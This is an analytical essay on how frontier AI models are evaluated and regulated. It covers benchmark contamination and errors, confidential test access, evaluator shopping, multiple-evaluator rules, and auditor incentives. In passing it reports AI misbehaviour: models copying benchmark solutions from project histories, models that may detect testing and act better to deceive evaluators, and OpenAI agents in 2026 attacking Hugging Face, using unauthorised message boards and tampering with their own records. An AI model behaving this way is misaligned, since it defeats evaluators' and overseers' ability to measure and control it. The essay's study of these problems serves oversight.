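The tasks and their solutions were also public. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Google's model reproduced the exact line numbers of one fix from the task's identification code alone.

These two flaws make each other worse. Because the test requires a particular function name, a model trained on the official fix passes while one that solves the problem independently fails. A developer that carefully kept the test out of its training data could therefore score lower than one that did not.

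OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 to be broken and software engineers judged 249 to be, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Some tasks were too easy because the checks accepted incomplete fixes, a problem the engineers found in 9.4 percent of tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent.

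Others had also found problems with SWE-bench Pro. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, who did not reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch's published protocol for the older test guards against this by deleting records of later changes and blocking internet access.

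Because the tasks were public, people who did not own the tests could find these errors. But OpenAI competes on these tests, and it began its first audit with tasks that its own model had failed, which was more likely to turn up unfairly hard tasks than unfairly easy ones. Its findings may well be right, and the LessWrong audit supports them, but a regulator could not leave the checking to whichever company had a reason to do it.

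### A private test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Most are unpublished, which should have prevented the copying that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. But according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see all the questions and solutions except for a set of 50.

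OpenAI then promoted its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2 percent, against a previous best of 2.0 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a LessWrong post saying that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted making mistakes. OpenAI's competitors had no access to the same material and could not check whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, though this does not prove that it did.

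The 50 problems OpenAI had not seen allow a partial check, since a model that had memorised the others should do worse on them. But with so few problems, a score of about 25 percent has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so a gap of five or ten points between the two sets could easily be chance.

Keeping FrontierMath's problems private did not make them correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June, about a year and a half after the benchmark first appeared, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 338. If the official answer to a problem was wrong, a model would have failed by solving it correctly and passed by memorising the answer key.

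Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified, but models learned its answers. FrontierMath limited who could see its answers, which left fewer people able to find its mistakes. Both tests would have been better if qualified people with no stake in the scores had checked them before developers and journalists began to rely on them. The checkers could have done this without publishing the questions.

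### Shared software and procedures

Evaluators can repeat and check each other's work more easily if they use the same tools. Inspect is free, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute that sends questions to models, scores the answers and keeps the records. Singapore offers a similar tool called Moonshot. A new evaluator can use either one instead of spending months writing its own. Epoch runs its version of SWE-bench Verified on Inspect. Epoch numbers each version and publishes the changes, so readers can see which scores they can fairly compare.

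In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* set out a shared procedure. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. The guidance asks evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, and then to divide the questions into three sets. With 500 questions, an evaluator might use 5 for trying things out, 370 for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 125 only once, for the final score. Without this split, the evaluator would score the model on the same questions it had used to improve the model's performance, and the result would be too high for the same reason as the score of the best of Meta's 27 versions. The guidance also tells evaluators to keep full records, note the exact versions of the model and code, and report error margins. It recommends preregistration,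 in which an evaluator fixes its experiments and drafts its report before it gets the model, because that makes it harder to change the method quietly after a disappointing result.

The guidance is not binding and covers only tests with automatic scoring. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, and most testing of AI agents. Those gaps matter for safety assessment, since agents were behind the break-ins of summer 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

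### Access to the rules

Companies also need to see the rules they must follow, and in Europe they have often had to pay for them. Private standards bodies write the EU's harmonised standards, and national standards organisations sell copies. In 2018, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four of these standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

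In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because a product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements. People may need to read them to know their rights and duties, or to check whether a product complies. The Court found that this public interest outweighed the commercial one, without deciding whether copyright protected the standards.

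The AI Act relies on harmonised standards in the same way, so the judgment's reasoning should extend to AI. Start-ups would then not have to pay for the documents, but they would still bear the cost of following them. The judgment concerned requests for access, not automatic publication, and gives nobody a right to see an evaluator's test questions.

In the US, the dispute is about a whole framework for reviewing models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary process that gives the federal government early access to frontier models, but the White House did not release the framework behind it. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the liberal Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute.

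They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for national security, but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A company that knows what reviewers look for can prepare its model and paperwork, while others have to guess. The letter does not show that the framework favours anyone, and outsiders could hardly have shown this without seeing it.

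The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if the government approves a model by secret criteria, people may suspect favouritism. If it restricts one, as it did with export controls on two of Anthropic's model lines, they may suspect a political motive. Publishing the criteria would let the government answer both suspicions, even if it kept the attack methods classified.

### A graded scheme

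These cases suggest giving different people access to different parts of an assessment. ISED proposes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an association of leading AI companies, also has three levels: public, trusted experts and private. But ISED defaults to openness and asks evaluators to justify what they withhold, while the Forum would share information more widely only when highly confident that this is safe. The Forum's caution makes sense for biological weapons, but as a general rule it would let companies keep most of their test results to themselves.

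A scheme for regulators could combine ISED's default with outside checking.

| Part of the assessment | Public | Accredited reviewers | Assessed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, protocol and scoring code | Yes, except ways past safeguards and the answers | Everything | Public version, plus the methods that beat its own safeguards |
| Model settings and error margins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw results | Totals and harmless examples | Everything | Its own results |
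| Held-out questions | How experts wrote and checked them, with samples | A random sample, or all of them | Those it contests |
| Redactions | The reason for each | The full text | The reason for each |

Reviewers could check a random sample of questions instead of reading them all. If 5 percent of a 338-question test were faulty, a random sample of 40 would include at least one faulty question nearly 90 percent of the time. If 42 percent were faulty, the sample would include about 17 faulty questions. The reviewers should include subject specialists, and neither the test's owner nor the assessed companies should choose the reviewers.

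A developer whose model failed could ask to see the tasks it got wrong and contest them, for example because a check required a function name that the instructions did not mention. A reviewer would decide by a fixed deadline. If the complaint succeeded, the evaluator should rescore every model, or only companies with time to complain would benefit. The evaluator would also have to replace any task it had revealed. Otherwise a company with ten models a year to assess would learn far more of the test than a start-up with one, much as the largest developers collected the most data from Chatbot Arena. Publishing the retired tasks, where that was safe, would give both companies the same practice material.

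Questions can also leak during the test, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers if the model runs there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who served their own models to Chatbot Arena could collect every request the models received. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers' models and evaluators' tests both need protection, but that current methods do too little to protect the tests. Until that improves, evaluators should assume that a developer may have seen any question sent to its computers.

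Redactions need specific reasons, as California's SB 813 requires of the evaluators it designates. If an evaluator writes "security" next to every blacked-out line, a reviewer can't tell whether the redactions prevent harm or just hide something embarrassing. If the evaluator writes that a passage describes a working attack on a flaw in a bank's software that the bank expects to fix by March, the reviewer can check the claim and ask for the passage to be published in April.

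## Are several evaluators better than one?

Several evaluators catch more mistakes than one if all their results count, but they can do worse if a developer may pick the result it likes and hide the rest. American policymakers have not settled whether to have more than one. By July 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies had each called for a single national body to assess frontier models, and later that month the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed licensing competing private bodies.

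### Three designs

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Developers could not then turn to a more lenient evaluator. But a public agency depends on the government of the day. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, resigned in July after about three months. The Trump administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic.

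Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run body under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates securities firms in the United States. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA works. Every brokerage firm must join, and industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry.

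Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a similar body for AI, funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent experts and people from the open-source community. A model would count as frontier if it scored above set levels on the body's benchmarks, and all other models would be exempt. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body would write its early tests in consultation with the developers and later create its own held-out tests.

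Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering something very similar. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, thought the idea was better than direct government regulation.

The third design is a market. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. A bank might have to keep fraudulent transactions below a set rate, for example, and a private regulator might build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark, who updated the proposal in 2026, favor this design because governments lack the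 technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry standards bodies have the skill but do not answer to voters. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this design too comes partly from a company it would regulate.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version built on IVOs and has influenced several American bills. The IVOs would check whether developers met the government's standards but would not punish those that failed. In the basic version, developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

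A single regulator is not necessarily strict. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, studied the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG found at least 13 firms that deserved the label, and FINRA had not applied it to any. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. These firms could not threaten to leave FINRA for a rival regulator.

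Thomas, who supports an industry-run body for AI, accepts that capture would be a concern. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while its AI counterpart might have a dozen, each with great political influence. He would counter the risk of capture with independent directors, whistleblower protections and a government agency willing to intervene. He also argues that a small membership would be easier for the agency to monitor.

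### Why divide the work

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives the best-known theoretical reason for having more than one regulator. In its model, as in the three-tier models that Dal Bó reviewed, a company gains if its regulators keep quiet. Two regulators who each learn only part of the truth can each hide less than a single regulator who knows everything, so the government can keep them honest at a lower cost.

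Suppose a developer would gain $10 million if it could release a model that has failed both a cyber test and a biology test. An evaluator that ran both tests could sell its silence for up to $10 million. If different evaluators ran the tests, either could stop the release by reporting honestly, so paying one to stay silent would gain the developer nothing unless it could buy the other's silence too.

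This argument assumes that both evaluators assess the developer. In a market for IVOs, the developer usually picks one. Laffont and Martimort's result therefore supports requiring two evaluations of the same developer, but gives little support for letting the developer choose between two evaluators.

Hadfield and Clark argue for having several private regulators because they expect them to invent better methods, and they think governments are unlikely to build the necessary technology themselves. Ball makes a similar case for his voluntary scheme, in which competing organisations would experiment with different ways of overseeing AI. For example, one evaluator might find that a model breaks into 10 percent of practice networks, while another gives the same model better tools and finds that it breaks into 30 percent. A regulator would need both results to learn that the first test was too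 weak.

Thomas objects that a government would have to run its own tests to know whether private evaluators were right, and so would duplicate their work. He would rather have one body that either performs the audits itself or sets procedures that are easy to check. A government could reduce the duplication by repeating only a random sample of evaluations, but it would still need people able to do them.

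### Paying evaluators to find problems

An early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), assumes that the government would require all private regulators to achieve public goals equally well, leaving them to compete on cost and convenience. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a game-theory model to find out what payments would make regulators do good work in such a market.

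Each regulator in the model chooses whether to invest in good tests. Good tests cost it one unit of profit and, in the main example, catch an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time. Poor tests cost nothing and catch nobody. Developers see this choice before deciding whether to take safety precautions. Those that skip precautions get to market faster but risk a disaster.

If a government pays regulators only a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, regulators learn to stop investing in good tests. When a regulator does invest, developers notice and start to behave safely. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses one unit, while a regulator with poor tests loses nothing. Once regulators stop investing, developers go back to skipping precautions.

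Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator an amount g for each developer it oversees and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. A regulator with good tests deters its developers and earns g − 1 after paying for the tests. A regulator with poor tests misses the unsafe developers and earns nothing, so any payment above 1 makes good tests worthwhile. If poor tests sometimes catch an unsafe developer, with probability p, regulators that use them sometimes keep the payment, so it must exceed 1/(1 − p²), or about 1.33 when p = 0.5.

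In a simulation of 50 regulators and 50 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers, vigilant payments led many regulators, though not all, to invest in good tests. Very large payments made regulators stricter but also slowed developers when the risk was small and faster development would have been better for society.

The market also did better overall than a government regulator with the same detection rate. The government regulator was better at preventing unsafe development, but it was just as strict where there was little danger. This result is less encouraging for frontier models, because Bova and colleagues find that excessive strictness is no longer an important concern when AI could greatly harm outsiders, which is the situation that laws on catastrophic risk are meant to address.

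The model also assigns developers to regulators, so it leaves out the main danger of a real market, which is that developers will look for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that developers would probably pay more for a favourable regulator. They also assume that the government can discover what a regulator missed. The FRONTIER Act has a rough equivalent of vigilant incentives, since an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. But suppose a careless IVO has ten clients, and each client's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The first catastrophe would take 100 years on average to expose the IVO, so the government would have to find the mistakes by retesting models.

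### What competition did to credit ratings and car inspections

Rating shopping means choosing whichever of several assessors is expected to give the most favourable result. The term comes from the credit rating industry, where agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American credit rating market until Fitch grew into a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study how competition affects ratings. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, so they could compare the older agencies' ratings of corporate borrowers in industries where Fitch was strong with their ratings in industries where it was weak.

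Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher where Fitch had a larger share of the market. These ratings also matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely and were worse at predicting which borrowers would default, which suggests that the borrowers had not simply become safer. Becker and Milbourn did not observe borrowers going from one agency to another, so the study does not prove that the decline in quality came from borrowers shopping for higher ratings. Competition may have reduced the profits that agencies expected to earn later, and with them the incentive to protect their reputations.

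A study of car inspections gives more direct evidence of customers' influence on inspectors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers choose where to have the test and have to pay for repairs if their car fails. The state limited the price of the test, so a garage could not attract customers by charging much less.

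Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Bennett and colleagues concluded that some garages used illegal leniency to enter the market. A regulator that wants new evaluators to enter would therefore have to watch the newest ones most closely.

All these garages had licences and tested for the same pollutants against the same limits. AI evaluators have more discretion, since they choose how long to search for a dangerous capability and how good the model's tools should be. They also have far fewer possible clients, so losing one frontier developer could cut an evaluator's income by a fifth, while losing one driver barely affects a garage. But journalists and rival developers are likely to scrutinise a frontier model's assessment much more closely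 than anyone scrutinises one car's exhaust test.

### Would AI developers shop for evaluators?

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market for IVOs would repeat the failure of the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate the packages. If one agency would not give a package the top grade, the bank could take it to another. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs would. An agency that turned away business would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came much later and did not threaten the agencies' survival.

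According to Scholl, IVOs would do the minimum the government's standards allowed and compete on speed and cost. Customers might not object, because other people would bear much of the harm if a model went wrong. Some might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, whereas a house buyer wants strict fire inspections. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers could stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl thinks this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

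That last argument is too strong. Random assignment stops evaluators competing for a developer's favour, but a regulator could still give more assignments to the evaluators that found the most problems when several tested the same model. Evaluators would then compete for the regulator's approval, though this could work too much like a bounty if the regulator rewarded only the problems found.

Supporters of IVOs rely mainly on licensing to hold them accountable. Fathom says IVOs would answer for real-world outcomes and would lose their licences if their work did not hold up. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman, who runs Fathom, add that a government could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. They also expect courts, insurers and large customers to give weight to verification, and an insurer that offered verified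 developers a discount would lose money if the IVOs were careless.

A licence deters carelessness only if an IVO expects to lose it. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement of a model. Thomas doubts that insurers could cover a true catastrophe. Private insurers offer American nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, and the government provides more above that.

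### Five evaluators and four rules

Suppose a regulator licenses five evaluators whose mistakes are independent of one another. Each has a 10 percent chance of passing an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance of failing a safe one.

If one pass is enough and nobody sees the failures, the developer of an unsafe model can keep trying. Five evaluators who are each right 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, will all correctly fail the model 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so it gets at least one pass 41 percent of the time. If all five must pass a model, a safe one is wrongly rejected 41 percent of the time for the same reason. If the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least three evaluators make a mistake, which happens about 0.9 percent of the time.

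| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 10% | 10% |
| One pass out of five is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must pass it | 0.001% | 41% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Shopping becomes more dangerous if one evaluator is especially lenient. If four evaluators are as careful as before but the fifth wrongly passes half of all unsafe models, a developer that can try all five will get an unsafe model through 67 percent of the time. Under the majority rule, an unsafe model would get through 2.8 percent of the time. Even if the fifth evaluator passed everything, that would rise to only 5 percent.

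Five assessments at $2 million each would also cost $10 million, five times as much as one. A regulator could instead require two evaluators and call in a third only if they disagreed. They would disagree 18 percent of the time, so the average cost would be about $4.4 million. The result would be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one evaluator.

### When evaluators make the same mistake

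The majority rule works so well in this example because the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Real evaluators might share a flawed test. Suppose each is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared test that misleads all five at once. The majority would then be wrong about 5 percent of the time, nearly six times as often as before. If all their errors came from the shared test, the majority would be wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single evaluator.

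A fault in shared software would affect every evaluator that used it. If the developer gave every evaluator the same restricted access, none could see what the restriction hid. And if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better, it could deceive them all, even if they had written their tests separately.

Funders can cause the same problem. If one foundation supported three of the five evaluators and owned shares in the developer, those three might all be reluctant to fail the developer's model, and they would form a majority. A regulator that counted five organisations would overestimate how many independent opinions it had. Regulators should ask each evaluator applying for a licence who funds it, whose tests and software it uses, and where its senior staff used to work.

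A regulator could also test directly for shared errors by commissioning a model with a hidden dangerous ability, giving it to all the evaluators without telling them, and comparing the results. If each evaluator independently missed the ability 10 percent of the time, a given pair would both miss it only 1 percent of the time. A much higher rate would show that their methods overlapped. A reliable estimate would require many such models, which would be expensive to build.

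### Too few evaluators to choose from

A majority of five evaluators is hard to arrange when only a handful of organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, can examine a frontier model in depth. The shortage also makes it harder for a regulator to threaten an evaluator with losing its licence. If a country has three licensed evaluators with full schedules and revokes one licence, it loses a third of its capacity and developers wait longer for the others, so the regulator would be under pressure to forgive bad work. To make the threat credible, it needs spare capacity, perhaps in a public institute that can take over assessments at short notice.

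Accreditation could limit the number of evaluators. Suppose it costs an evaluator $200,000 a year in paperwork, secure premises and outside checks. A specialist that carries out two assessments a year would have to add $100,000 to the price of each, while a large firm that carries out 40 would add $5,000. A university group that knows more than anyone about one biological risk might therefore never apply. Assessment fees create the same problem for small developers.

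Large evaluators could also buy small ones. Bova and colleagues doubt that a regulatory market would be independent or innovative if this happened or if barriers to entry were high, and they suggest that governments pay newcomers to enter. A regulator could also accredit a specialist for one kind of test, so a biology group would not have to prove it could audit a company's finances or computer security. It could offer a newcomer a provisional licence at low cost and then repeat many of the newcomer's first evaluations, to guard against the leniency that Bennett and colleagues found among new garages.

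### Accepting another country's result

Developers could save money if one assessment counted in several places. Hadfield and Clark suggest mutual recognition, in which a government accepts tests that a private regulator carried out elsewhere against a common standard. Hadfield and Freedman imagine a trusted network of countries that accept each other's licensed IVOs, which would help governments that cannot afford to license their own.

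Mutual recognition also lets developers seek approval in the most lenient country. If ten countries accept each other's licensing decisions, approval from one careless licensing office lets a developer enter all ten markets. Governments could reduce this risk by accepting each other's evidence but making their own decisions. If an evaluator in one country found that a model broke into 18 of 100 practice networks, another country could apply its own limit of, say, 15 to that result without repeating the test. Each country would also need the right to retest a sample of models and to be told when another country suspends an evaluator.

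### Making developers report every engagement

The 41 percent figure applies only if developers can hide failures, so the cheapest protection against evaluator shopping is to make them disclose every failure. If a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and learns only that one evaluator passed it, the regulator should put the probability that the model is safe at 90 percent. If the regulator also learns that four other evaluators failed the model, that probability falls to about 1 in 730.

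The rule has to cover unfinished evaluations as well as finished reports. Under the FRONTIER Act a developer could not hold back an IVO's report, but it could dismiss the evaluator before the report was written if it expected a bad result. A stricter rule would make developers register each engagement with the regulator before testing began, and would require an evaluator that left early to explain why and hand over its results so far. That rule should also cover free trials and informal conversations about the likely result, because a developer could use them to find the most lenient evaluator.

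Developers sometimes change evaluators for good reasons, such as price, delays or a lack of expertise, so a ban on switching would go too far. Making every failure public could also discourage early testing. A regulator could keep early test results confidential, as long as it saw them and the developer could not later present only the successful ones.

Disclosure would not stop evaluators from becoming lenient in the hope of future work. If a New York garage passed a car the first time, it had no failed test to disclose. Preventing leniency depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, and on whether the regulator repeats enough of the work to catch generous results.

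### Which assessments public bodies should do

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine cases, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. They rated each case on how uncertain and severe the risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did more where the risks were lower and there were many companies or products to check, as with radio devices and company accounts.

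Stein and colleagues used these cases to develop three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is, based on the risks, the difficulty of checking and the sensitivity of the information. It then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do the work, which depends on how many audits there will be. Finally, it picks the kind of auditor that fits both answers. The researchers think auditors that companies choose for themselves are suitable only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.

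For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks, access to a model's internal workings or sensitive information. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon with its safeguards removed would qualify. A public body could do the work itself or appoint outside specialists. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's risk management and security, and run standard benchmarks through the same interface customers use.

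This division would also limit the damage from rating shopping. Public officials can easily repeat a standard benchmark, so a private evaluator that inflated the score would risk being caught. It is much harder to tell whether an evaluator tried hard enough to make a model misbehave, but developers would not choose the evaluator for that work.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff, and that a single threat might require a dozen people. The US institute had about a dozen staff in 2024. They call their estimate rough, and they based it on the size of other regulators and an American AI industry worth $25 billion. The industry has grown a great deal since then, although the number of audits need not grow as fast as revenue. The study also recorded who audits each industry but did not measure how well the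 auditing works, so the pattern it found may reflect political history as much as good design.

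## Who should choose and pay the evaluators, and who decides what they publish?

In the best experiment on the subject, auditors measuring factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat became much more honest once the factories no longer chose or paid them. AI developers still choose most of the people who evaluate them, and an evaluator that refuses their money still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. A common fund to pay evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem. Someone other than the developer would also have to assign the evaluators, guarantee their access to models and settle disputes about what they may publish.

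### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and reported the readings to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the Board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

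In practice the Board barely looked at the reports, because it did not believe them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

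The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, a factory had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

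Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often by recording a figure just below it. Under the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. So the improvement did not simply come from more honest firms joining the new system.

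About six months after the last audit, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Those under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

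Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the Board's penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed a factory's behaviour only where it expected them to lead to penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner water.

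### From factories to AI models

Evaluators in both industries have the same incentive to please clients, but the experiment has several features that AI evaluation lacks. An engineer can go back to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. If a second AI evaluator finds that a model can break into a network after the first did not, the first may have been dishonest, or it may have had worse tools and less time. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work better for tasks that others can repeat exactly, such as scoring stored records of what a model did.

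Gujarat also had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators. An auditor in Gujarat could learn what it needed in three one-day visits, while an AI evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. For complicated work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

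The researchers tested all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one achieved. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise when they began. They also think the changes depend on each other. For example, a central fund would do little if factories could still pick the auditors with the most lenient reputations. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

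Penalties matter for AI too, because if nothing happens to a developer after a bad report, an honest evaluator will produce better information but not necessarily safer models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

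### Free credits and the wish to be invited back

METR takes no money from AI companies, but the free credits it accepts for running their models can be worth a lot. METR (2026) disclosed that a hacker had stolen one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used free credits from a model developer that would have cost about $600,000.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of its free credits. They spent most of this on AI models that helped them read about 1,300 very long records of the agents' work and more than 70,000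 of the agents' messages and files.

One of those models belonged to the same family as the agents in the attack, so, as TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out, the inquiry's tool, subject and funding all came from one company. The credits were worth less than 1 percent of the $71 million that donors had recently promised METR, so METR could probably have paid for them. It could not have bought the rest of what OpenAI provided, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, conversations with staff and permission to use the models much faster than ordinary customers can.

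OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. In a separate summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) lists questions that the agreement excluded, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how good its own investigation was. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but the inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The published report still includes plenty that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, including the agents' efforts to tamper with their own records, but readers cannot tell what the concern about future access changed.

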